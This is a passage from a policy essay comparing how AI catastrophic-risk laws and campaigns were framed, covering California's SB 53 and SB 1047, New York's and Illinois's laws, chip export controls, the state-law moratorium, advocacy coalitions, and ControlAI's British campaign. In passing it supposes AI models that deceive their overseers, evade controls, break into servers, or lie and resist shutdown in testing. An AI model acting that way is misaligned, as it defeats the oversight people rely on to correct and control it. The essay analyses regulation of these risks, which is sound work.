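| Main duties | Report very large training runs | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, annual audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and incidents |
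| Maximum civil penalty | None set by the order | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Outcome | Revoked January 2025 | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 |

SB 53 is more explicit about loss of control than the bill Newsom vetoed. It makes evading human control its own category, and its findings list "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks.

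SB 53 covers misuse more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Suppose a criminal gang followed a model's detailed instructions to black out a city with a cyberattack. SB 1047 would have counted that as a critical harm if the damage was large enough. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carried it out without meaningful human supervision, so it would probably exclude the gang's attack. Judging by the definitions alone, the bill that became law gave more weight to loss of control and less to misuse.

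But it requires far less of developers. The largest must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model is deceiving its overseers. SB 1047 would have barred release if the resulting risk of critical harm was unreasonable. SB 53 requires the company to disclose a summary of its findings but lets it release the model if its own framework allows it. Developers can also be fined for breaking the commitments in their frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to limit those commitments.

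The penalties differ greatly too. SB 1047's fines would have applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model just over the $100 million training-cost threshold, they could have reached about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a billion-dollar training run, they could have reached $100 million and $300 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to most of its duties.

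The incident rules also leave a gap, because loss of control of a model is reportable in its own right only if it kills or injures someone. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, its developer would have to report this only in special cases, mainly if the model deceived the developer to get past controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 1047's broader clause on unrequested behaviour would have covered more of these cases. For people who mainly fear loss of control, SB 53 is therefore better worded than SB 1047, but its provisions address their concern less well. The Center for AI Safety, in its newsletter *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel".

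### Why Newsom signed one and not the other

Newsom's complaint about size does not explain well why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is at least as focused on big companies. It also takes no more account of whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers might need a law later. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) emphasised that a state department would recommend updates every year, which partly answers his wish for rules that keep pace with the technology. Perhaps he also cared less about which companies were covered once the duties were light.

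The governor's complaint about evidence received a fuller answer from a study of frontier AI, which he asked three academics and policy experts to lead after the veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that evidence should include modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as harms already observed, which gave the governor a standard that a law about future catastrophes could meet. They acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, but thought California needed to plan for them anyway.

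The report endorsed no bill, but it clearly influenced SB 53. The report recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, and the law contains all three. Some of the law's findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word, including one on balancing benefits against "material risks". In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) also called the report a roadmap.

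The reasons politicians gave in public changed much less. Newsom said the law would protect public safety, cybersecurity and national security, and did not mention loss of control. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to turn companies' voluntary promises into common rules. In an interview with Zeff, published as *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Wiener called the wider discussion "in some ways, existential", which was franker than his letter to Lofgren. Still, both men mostly led with accepted reasons, even though the statute named both misuse and loss of control.

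Industry's position had also changed. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) noted bipartisan votes and support from AI companies. The group is affiliated with one of the bill's sponsors, so it had reason to stress both. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little from a law that requires its rivals to do the same. But companies probably found SB 53 easier to accept because it required less, so their support and the lighter duties should not count as two separate explanations.

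Timing also helped. In 2024 Newsom could point to the US AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. By September 2025 Biden's order had been revoked and the institute had been replaced by CAISI, which had narrower aims. In his signing message, Newsom cited the lack of a comprehensive federal framework as a reason for California to lead.

So much changed at once that nobody can say exactly how much each change mattered. The lighter duties probably explain the most, since they also account for some of the industry support. The wording is the one change that might have made the bill harder to sign. If naming loss of control had been enough to make Newsom refuse a bill, he would have refused SB 53. This suggests that a sponsor who leads with security in public can still get a law passed that names loss of control. It doesn't show that the wording helped, and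 it shows little about speeches, because few voters read statutory definitions.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

When Bommasani and colleagues finished their work in June 2025, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would make frontier developers publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits. Both states have since passed laws.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that month. Its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and it covered both weapons and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. As in California, the governor's signature came with much smaller penalties, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10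 million to $1 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California generally allows.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028. The audit requirement was one of the stricter duties in SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

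The European Union has gone further than any American state in naming loss of control. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The code doesn't require a risk to involve a minimum number of deaths. Developers who sign it agree to assess these risks and to put a model on the market only if they judge the risks acceptable.

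Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds developers whether or not they sign. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and lets the European Commission impose them on these developers from August 2026. Openly naming loss of control did not prevent the EU from including large penalties in its law, though the EU was already regulating technology companies much more heavily than American states do.

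### What federal preemption threatens

Federal law could preempt, or override, the American state laws, suspending or replacing them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, months after the Senate had voted down a moratorium on them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and accuses states of forcing ideological bias into models, citing a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination as an example. The objection about bias has little to do with laws on catastrophic risk, but the objection about a patchwork applies to any rule that differs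 between states, whatever reasons its sponsors gave.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to preempt them since December 2025.

Congress has clearer power to override the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill to do so. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year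 preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Advocates who fear loss of control might still gain from such a trade. SB 53 requires no audits, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. A federal law with regular audits could therefore address the risk better than the state laws it displaces. A freeze on state laws without strong federal duties would be a clear loss for them, because it would remove the only binding American rules that name loss of control.

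Congress also has little evidence about how well the state laws work. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, and California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary of incident reports until 2027.

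## What has leading only with accepted reasons achieved and risked?

In early 2025, the federal government restricted exports of one of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and officials justified the controls with reasons that almost everyone in Washington already accepted. Nvidia alone wrote off about $4.5 billion. By comparison, the largest fine under California's SB 53, which names loss of control as a risk, is $1 million per violation. National security has the longest record of any accepted reason in American AI policy, but campaigns about children, jobs and states' powers grew quickly in 2025 and 2026.

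### Chips and China

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), stressed the chips' military uses. In the rule itself, BIS (2022) said such chips could help China modernise its military, develop weapons of mass destruction and commit human rights abuses. Officials gave a broader aim at a briefing six days later. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), they tied the rules to a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who had wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

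Many people who feared an AI catastrophe welcomed the controls anyway. They thought American developers were more likely than Chinese ones to work seriously on keeping AI under control. If so, slowing China would make a careful developer more likely to reach very advanced AI first, or would give everyone more time for safety research. The United States could slow China because training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips that depend on American technology. Some advocates also thought the controls proved that governments could regulate AI through computing power.

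Others in the same circles were uneasy from the start. Officials wanted to hold back China's technology, not AI in general, so the two groups would eventually want different things. China might also conclude that it was in a race and try harder.

The controls needed frequent repair. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it passed two thresholds. One was for speed, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the limit was 4,800. The other was for how quickly the chip exchanged data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both:

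624 × 8 = 4,992, with a connection of 600 gigabytes per second

Nvidia cut the chip's connection speed to 400, kept its processing speed the same, and legally sold the result to China as the A800. BIS removed the connection threshold a year later. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20, which scored about 2,400.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China | Tighter |
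| October 2023 | BIS drops the connection threshold, which stops sales of the A800 | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with limits on sales to most countries | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Trump administration requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will rescind the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
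| January 2026 | It opens the way to sales of the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote access to chips in third countries | Tighter |

The January 2026 change was large. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the speed measure, more than six times the H20's score, and BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The bureau's announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), attached security requirements and cited President Trump's decision the month before to allow the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later pressed his staff to approve applications faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's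 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The November tightening followed a scandal. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. She had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities were investigating for suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. The existing controls covered chip shipments, but not the use of chips over the internet from another country.

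*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called this the first policy response to the Huang scandal. BIS skipped the usual period of public comment, as Johnson (2026) explained in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

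This frame has done well on adoption and durability. The controls have lasted more than four years and through a change of president, though their strength has varied.

### The Romney framework

Security arguments have had less success with rules for American developers. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, said the testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to a 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

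In April 2024 Romney published a framework for reducing extreme AI risks with Jack Reed (a Democrat), Jerry Moran (a Republican) and Angus King (an independent). The framework covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. It applied to models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were either general-purpose or meant for sensitive work such as bioengineering. Developers would have to notify the government of large training runs, protect the models from theft and get a licence before release. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would have to know who their customers were. The senators left open whether a new agency, an existing department or a coordinating body should be in charge.

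Licensing would have depended only on precautions against the four risks, which did not include loss of control. A model that lied to its operators and tried to avoid shutdown in testing could have been licensed if it refused every question about pathogens and was a poor hacker. Still, the government would have known who was training such models and would have had an office with experts who could study them.

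In December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced a bill based on the framework, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. Despite its title, the companies it would have regulated were mostly American. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to check the largest models for safeguards against the same dangers. That Congress ended about two weeks later without voting on the bill, and Romney retired. A bill introduced so late had almost no chance of passing, whatever reasons its sponsors gave, so its failure is weak evidence against their framing.

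### The moratorium on state laws

Arguments about domestic harms won a clearer victory in 2025. In May the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. In the Senate, commerce committee chair Ted Cruz tied the clause to federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills.

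Child-safety groups objected that states had acted against AI-generated sexual images of children and harmful chatbots while Congress had done little. Musicians feared losing laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI imitations of their voices. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to defend states' powers, and forty attorneys general from both parties had already objected. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the House bill without knowing the clause was in it. She called it a violation of states' rights and added that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

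Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cared about children and musicians. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. It exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, provided they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics thought companies would use that condition to defeat the exemptions, and Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

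The vote margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. The outcome had depended on a few Republicans whose votes the leadership needed, and they talked mostly about children, creators and states. Advocates worried about catastrophe still gained a great deal, because the moratorium would probably have blocked SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. Some of them, and Anthropic's chief executive, had openly argued against the moratorium because of the dangers of advanced AI, but senators could vote to remove it without agreeing with them about loss of control.

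### "Protect What's Human"

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, adopted similar themes in February 2026, when it launched an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) quotes an advertisement about the hands that built America and a warning from FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, about lost jobs and AI's influence on young minds. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after using a chatbot, spoke for parents. North Carolina's share of the budget was $1.2 million, according to the local news site Cardinal & Pine (2026), and the campaign there aimed to convince state lawmakers that they were running out of time.

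FLI had a reason to choose these themes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and harm to relationships. But FLI was also openly building a coalition around a text that would ban superintelligence.

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, The Verge, 4 March 2026) described how about 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. They included church leaders, union officials, left-wing organisers and allies of Trump. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the meeting, deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Nguyen dated the meeting to early January, but FLI's own page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives 26 to 28 January and lists people from the conservative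 Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, MIRI and PauseAI US among those attending.

Several of the resulting declaration's 33 principles are about children, such as one on testing chatbots for whether they encourage suicidal thoughts. Others would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Developers also could not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without people or resist being shut down. In the preamble, FLI justified the principles by citing threats to jobs, family, faith, privacy, democracy and national security, and did not mention extinction. FLI was arguing for something close to a ban, but with much more familiar arguments than the frightening one the Gladstone assessment had used for a licensing regime.

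Support for the declaration was unusually broad. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also lists ControlAI and PauseAI, which talk openly about extinction. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, told Nguyen that her union could have pressed lawmakers about child safety alone, but that an alliance with other unions, churches and people from the opposing party would make lawmakers more nervous.

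The signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, though. A teachers' union that signed because of chatbots in schools has not promised to spend money lobbying against superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute cannot support candidates because it is a charity. It says it brought more than 650 people to a follow-up assembly in Washington. So far the campaign has gained attention and allies but no major legislation, and no American law contains the declaration's ban.

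### Humans First

Humans First began as a similar, smaller experiment. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall with Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, and Jeremy Ornstein, who became known through the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later it became a conservative group fighting for an "America First AI policy", led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original idea could not have succeeded because the left and the right used different language and worked in completely different ways.

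On 18 May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. Trump's order of 2 June fell well short of that because its testing was voluntary. The letter may have helped bring about the order, though the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had already alarmed officials.

Humans First had less room to persuade people in September, when well-known technologists were warning about loss of control. On Fox News radio, *Nonprofit Wants Guardrails and a 'Humans First' Approach to A.I.* (Toldi, 2026) presented the group along with the news that Trump disagreed with them. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group's platform included both measures by October. The issues Kremer chose fit her politics, and she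 said she had joined because of chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults commit crimes or take their own lives.

Humans First has also faced questions about its origins, as advocates with accepted reasons and wealthy backers often do. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the effective altruism movement and financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner reported that these origins made some Trump allies wonder whether wealthy interests were hiding behind a grassroots campaign. Kremer replied that the group was independent before she joined and had taken nothing from Moskovitz. In 2023 Politico had made a broader complaint that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute, was paying the salaries of staff in the offices of senators working on AI. Horizon replied that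 it did not select people for their beliefs about long-term risk or pursue particular policies. Many people in that network had discussed catastrophe openly, so candour about the danger does not protect advocates from questions about money. But someone who learns that a child-safety campaigner's backers mainly fear extinction has reason to feel misled about the campaign's motives as well as its funding.

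### When the remedy fits only the frame

Officials who adopt a measure for one reason tend to leave out whatever that reason does not require. The November chip rule exempts computing for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not think they pose the same national security threat. Sales to companies based in the United States are also exempt from the new licences for the five countries, if the exporters report them. Both exemptions make sense if the problem is the Chinese military, but less sense if any developer could lose control of its AI, since American companies have the most advanced models. BIS's examples of threats were better weapons, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation, all of which are things people do with AI.

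The moratorium nearly produced a worse result. If Blackburn had kept to her compromise with Cruz, the laws on children and singers might have survived while the freeze blocked SB 53. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws followed the same pattern. It asked officials to draft a federal law that would override those laws but spare the ones on child safety. The exception addressed the argument about children but did not help anyone who had used that argument to protect laws on catastrophic risk.

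Some adopted child-safety measures have even less to do with loss of control. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. These could help families, but they do not affect how anyone trains an advanced model. Some measures also have drawbacks that worry other supporters of regulation. A critical Spitfire News report on Humans First pointed out that laws meant to protect minors can make adults upload identity documents to use the internet, and that hackers have already stolen such data.

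Advocates who borrow a political movement's language may also have to defend its other demands, even when those have little to do with the risk they care about. A conservative group, for example, may find that visa restrictions fit well with export controls. But *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 security plan by Hendrycks and two co-authors, recommended easing immigration for AI scientists to make the United States more competitive.

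The best reply is that governments can reuse what they build. Under the November rule, overseas data centres have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. A government that wanted to cap training runs, as Gladstone proposed, would need much the same information about data centres at home. Some senators also want the Commerce Department to track chips after sale. That tracking could help countries verify an agreement on advanced AI, even if its sponsors were thinking only about smuggling.

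But that reply depends on a later decision. Officials who can trace chips to a Chinese customer do not automatically have authority over an American laboratory, and a company that accepted the first use may oppose the second. New Orleans suggests putting the stronger remedy in the text from the start and explaining it in familiar terms. FLI has shown that a broad coalition will sign such a text, but legislators would soon ask what the remedy was for, and they would have to keep it in through committee hearings and amendments.

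### When the politics change

If the reason for controlling chips is rivalry with China, better relations with China weaken that reason. Officials could loosen the controls in 2025 and 2026 without deciding that AI was less dangerous. After the November rule was issued, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that Commerce was late to act. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule.

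Business interests also favor looser controls. A government that takes a share of the revenue from chip sales, as Trump arranged for the H20, has a financial reason to approve more sales. Advocates who feared uncontrolled AI had no comparable bargaining power, and they could hardly complain that the government was abandoning their reason for the controls, because the government had never adopted that reason.

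The argument for states' powers also proved fragile. Five months after Republican governors helped defeat the moratorium, a Republican president signed an order against state AI laws. Congress has not overridden those laws, so the July 2025 victory has held, but advocates have had to defend it repeatedly.

The security argument also repaired the controls, which supports leading with accepted reasons. BIS filed the rule amid predictions of intense oversight from Congress, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend the controls to remote access. Other bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for sales to China or would press allies to match American restrictions. ABC News reported that many lawmakers thought the existing rules were full of loopholes.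 They remained worried about China while the president was seeking a truce, and a scandal gave them a chance to act.

It is not clear that a warning about uncontrolled AI would have lasted longer. Biden's 2023 executive order, which mentioned that danger, has been revoked, while the 2022 chip controls are still in force. The comparison is imperfect because an executive order is easier to revoke than a regulation. But the White House was still rejecting warnings about loss of control in September 2026, so few officials there would have refused a chip sale on that ground.

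### Does security language speed up the race?

Besides narrowing a remedy, securitisation can lead officials to see advanced AI as a weapon. They may then try to build it faster than their rivals, which is the opposite of what many advocates want.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang tried to prevent this by treating superintelligence as a matter of national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, a company with a large defence contract. They named three threats: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. This is dual-rationale advocacy because they lead with an accepted reason, national security, but also name the loss of human control.

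Their main idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear deterrence. If the United States rushed to build superintelligence and lost control of it, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if the United States kept control, it might be able to dominate China. China therefore has a reason to sabotage the project in either case, perhaps by hacking or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. If the United States expects this, it has a reason not to try. The argument would still persuade a general who thinks AI will always obey orders, because that general would fear a rival's obedient superintelligence.

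The three authors did not think a technical fix would be enough. They saw making today's models follow instructions as a well-defined research problem, but thought it would be much harder to steer a large population of AI systems that were rapidly improving themselves. They also wanted states to track AI chips, protect model weights from theft and agree on how to respond to threatening projects.

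But they also advised governments on how to compete, including by adopting AI-enabled weapons and making more chips at home. An official could take that advice and ignore the rest. Deterrence also depends on each side knowing what the other is doing and judging correctly when to attack. A government that feared sabotage might hide its project or hurry to finish it.

A week after the strategy came out, Leicht questioned the assumption behind it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He saw little sign that the American security agencies were taking over AI. The defence contracts were small, and when Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for data centres, he talked mostly about civilian benefits. Leicht thought predictions of a takeover could help cause one, because other groups would frame their own proposals in terms of security to keep up. Some of those predicting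 one also had something to gain. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out competitors, and safety advocates could win over Republicans who would not regulate an ordinary commercial product but might want a strategic weapon to be reliable.

Leicht gave several reasons to resist the change. Governments could classify the evidence and dismiss outside experts, and voters would lose their say over the risks. Countries without access to advanced AI might feel threatened enough to fight. Military involvement could damage a commercial industry that was already ahead. It could also turn competition between companies into competition between armed forces, which would have even more reason to cut corners. He also thought the change would be very hard to reverse, because agencies and contractors would defend their new budgets and secrets.

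Events since then support part of this. The NSA now sets classified standards for AI models, so outsiders have less to examine. The claim about reversal looks weaker for trade rules, since the Trump administration relaxed chip controls within a few years of their introduction, but budgets and secrecy may be harder to undo. Models also became much better at hacking in 2026, which would have interested the NSA whatever advocates said, so self-fulfilling predictions are not the only explanation for the change.

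Khlaaf and West (2025) argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an AI Now Institute paper, that AI companies and AI safety organisations were using talk of an arms race and of existential risk to weaken the safety standards for military AI. They compared this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year. That would allow about 34,000 deaths a year in a country of 340 million, but officials and the public could examine the limit and reject it. Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI, so in Khlaaf and West's view the people who promote the technology have been setting the limits themselves.

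An example with invented numbers shows how someone could use catastrophe this way. Suppose a defence official believes that falling behind China would add one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths. The official could use that figure to excuse almost any accident from putting an unreliable targeting system into service early. The argument depends entirely on the belief about China, for which the official may have very little evidence. Advocates who state the risk of extinction openly are therefore open to Khlaaf and West's criticism too, particularly if they combine it with appeals to rivalry.

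But Khlaaf and West group companies that want military contracts with organisations that want more testing. They propose holding military AI to the same engineering standards as other systems that can kill people, which many of those organisations would support. They also offer more evidence that military AI standards are weak than that safety advocates weakened them. The armed forces and their suppliers had their own reasons to move quickly.

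Defenders of export controls deny that the controls speed up the race. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* points out that some Western efforts to work with China on safety frameworks succeeded while the controls were in effect. Chinese companies and officials also have their own reasons to fear a disaster, so they may take precautions without Western help. On that view, limiting China's chips while continuing to talk is better than doing either alone. Critics answer that the controls have soured relations and made a wider agreement harder to reach. Both sides could be right. China would have wanted its own advanced chips in any case, and American companies were already racing one another, so it is very hard to measure how much the language of security added to the race.

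## How have lawmakers responded when extinction is named openly?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including prominent researchers and the heads of the major AI companies. The statement gave no other reason for concern. It also proposed no policy, so people who wanted a worldwide halt to AI development could sign it along with people who only wanted more safety research.

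Governments took several steps in the next six months. In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made safety pledges to the White House. The pledges were non-binding and applied only to future models more capable than existing ones, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a "bridge to government action". Biden issued his executive order at the end of October. At Britain's request, six leading companies also published their plans for managing risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*.

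The AI Safety Newsletter observed that Congress held no vote on significant AI legislation that year. It listed cyberattacks and biological weapons as the catastrophic risks that Biden's order targeted. Officials had been warned about extinction and responded mostly with measures on misuse. They also had other reasons to act, since ChatGPT had come out only six months before the statement.

When the campaign group ControlAI started lobbying British legislators in December 2024, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement warning of extinction from AI.

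### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. It began with no contacts in Parliament and wrote to every member. When a member agrees to meet, ControlAI's staff explain the extinction risk and ask the member to sign a public statement. They then encourage signatories to speak about the subject and to act on it in Parliament. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, argues that countries will accept the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence only if their leaders understand the danger. This is close to MIRI's reasoning.

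The briefings are blunter than the statement. The statement opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for helping growth and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security". It ends by calling for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A cautious MP could sign this without personally predicting extinction. Although it opens by mentioning extinction, the statement is closer to dual-rationale than to extinction-first advocacy.

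By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had done most of the work, in more than 160 meetings. Roughly half of the politicians they briefed who had not already supported the campaign went on to sign. The House of Lords had also held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk.

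These figures come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, who compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied data and commented on a draft. The writers disclosed all this and asked readers to criticise their work. They chose well-known, fairly successful campaigns that differed in method and size, then compared how fast each had recruited, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient, and that donors should give it more money.

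Only six of the eight campaigns recruited members of Parliament. Of the other two, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The yearly rates below are calculated from the two authors' totals.

| Campaign | What the politicians did | Recruits | Time | Recruits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed its statement | 125, with 93 at Westminster | 16 months | 94, or 70 at Westminster |
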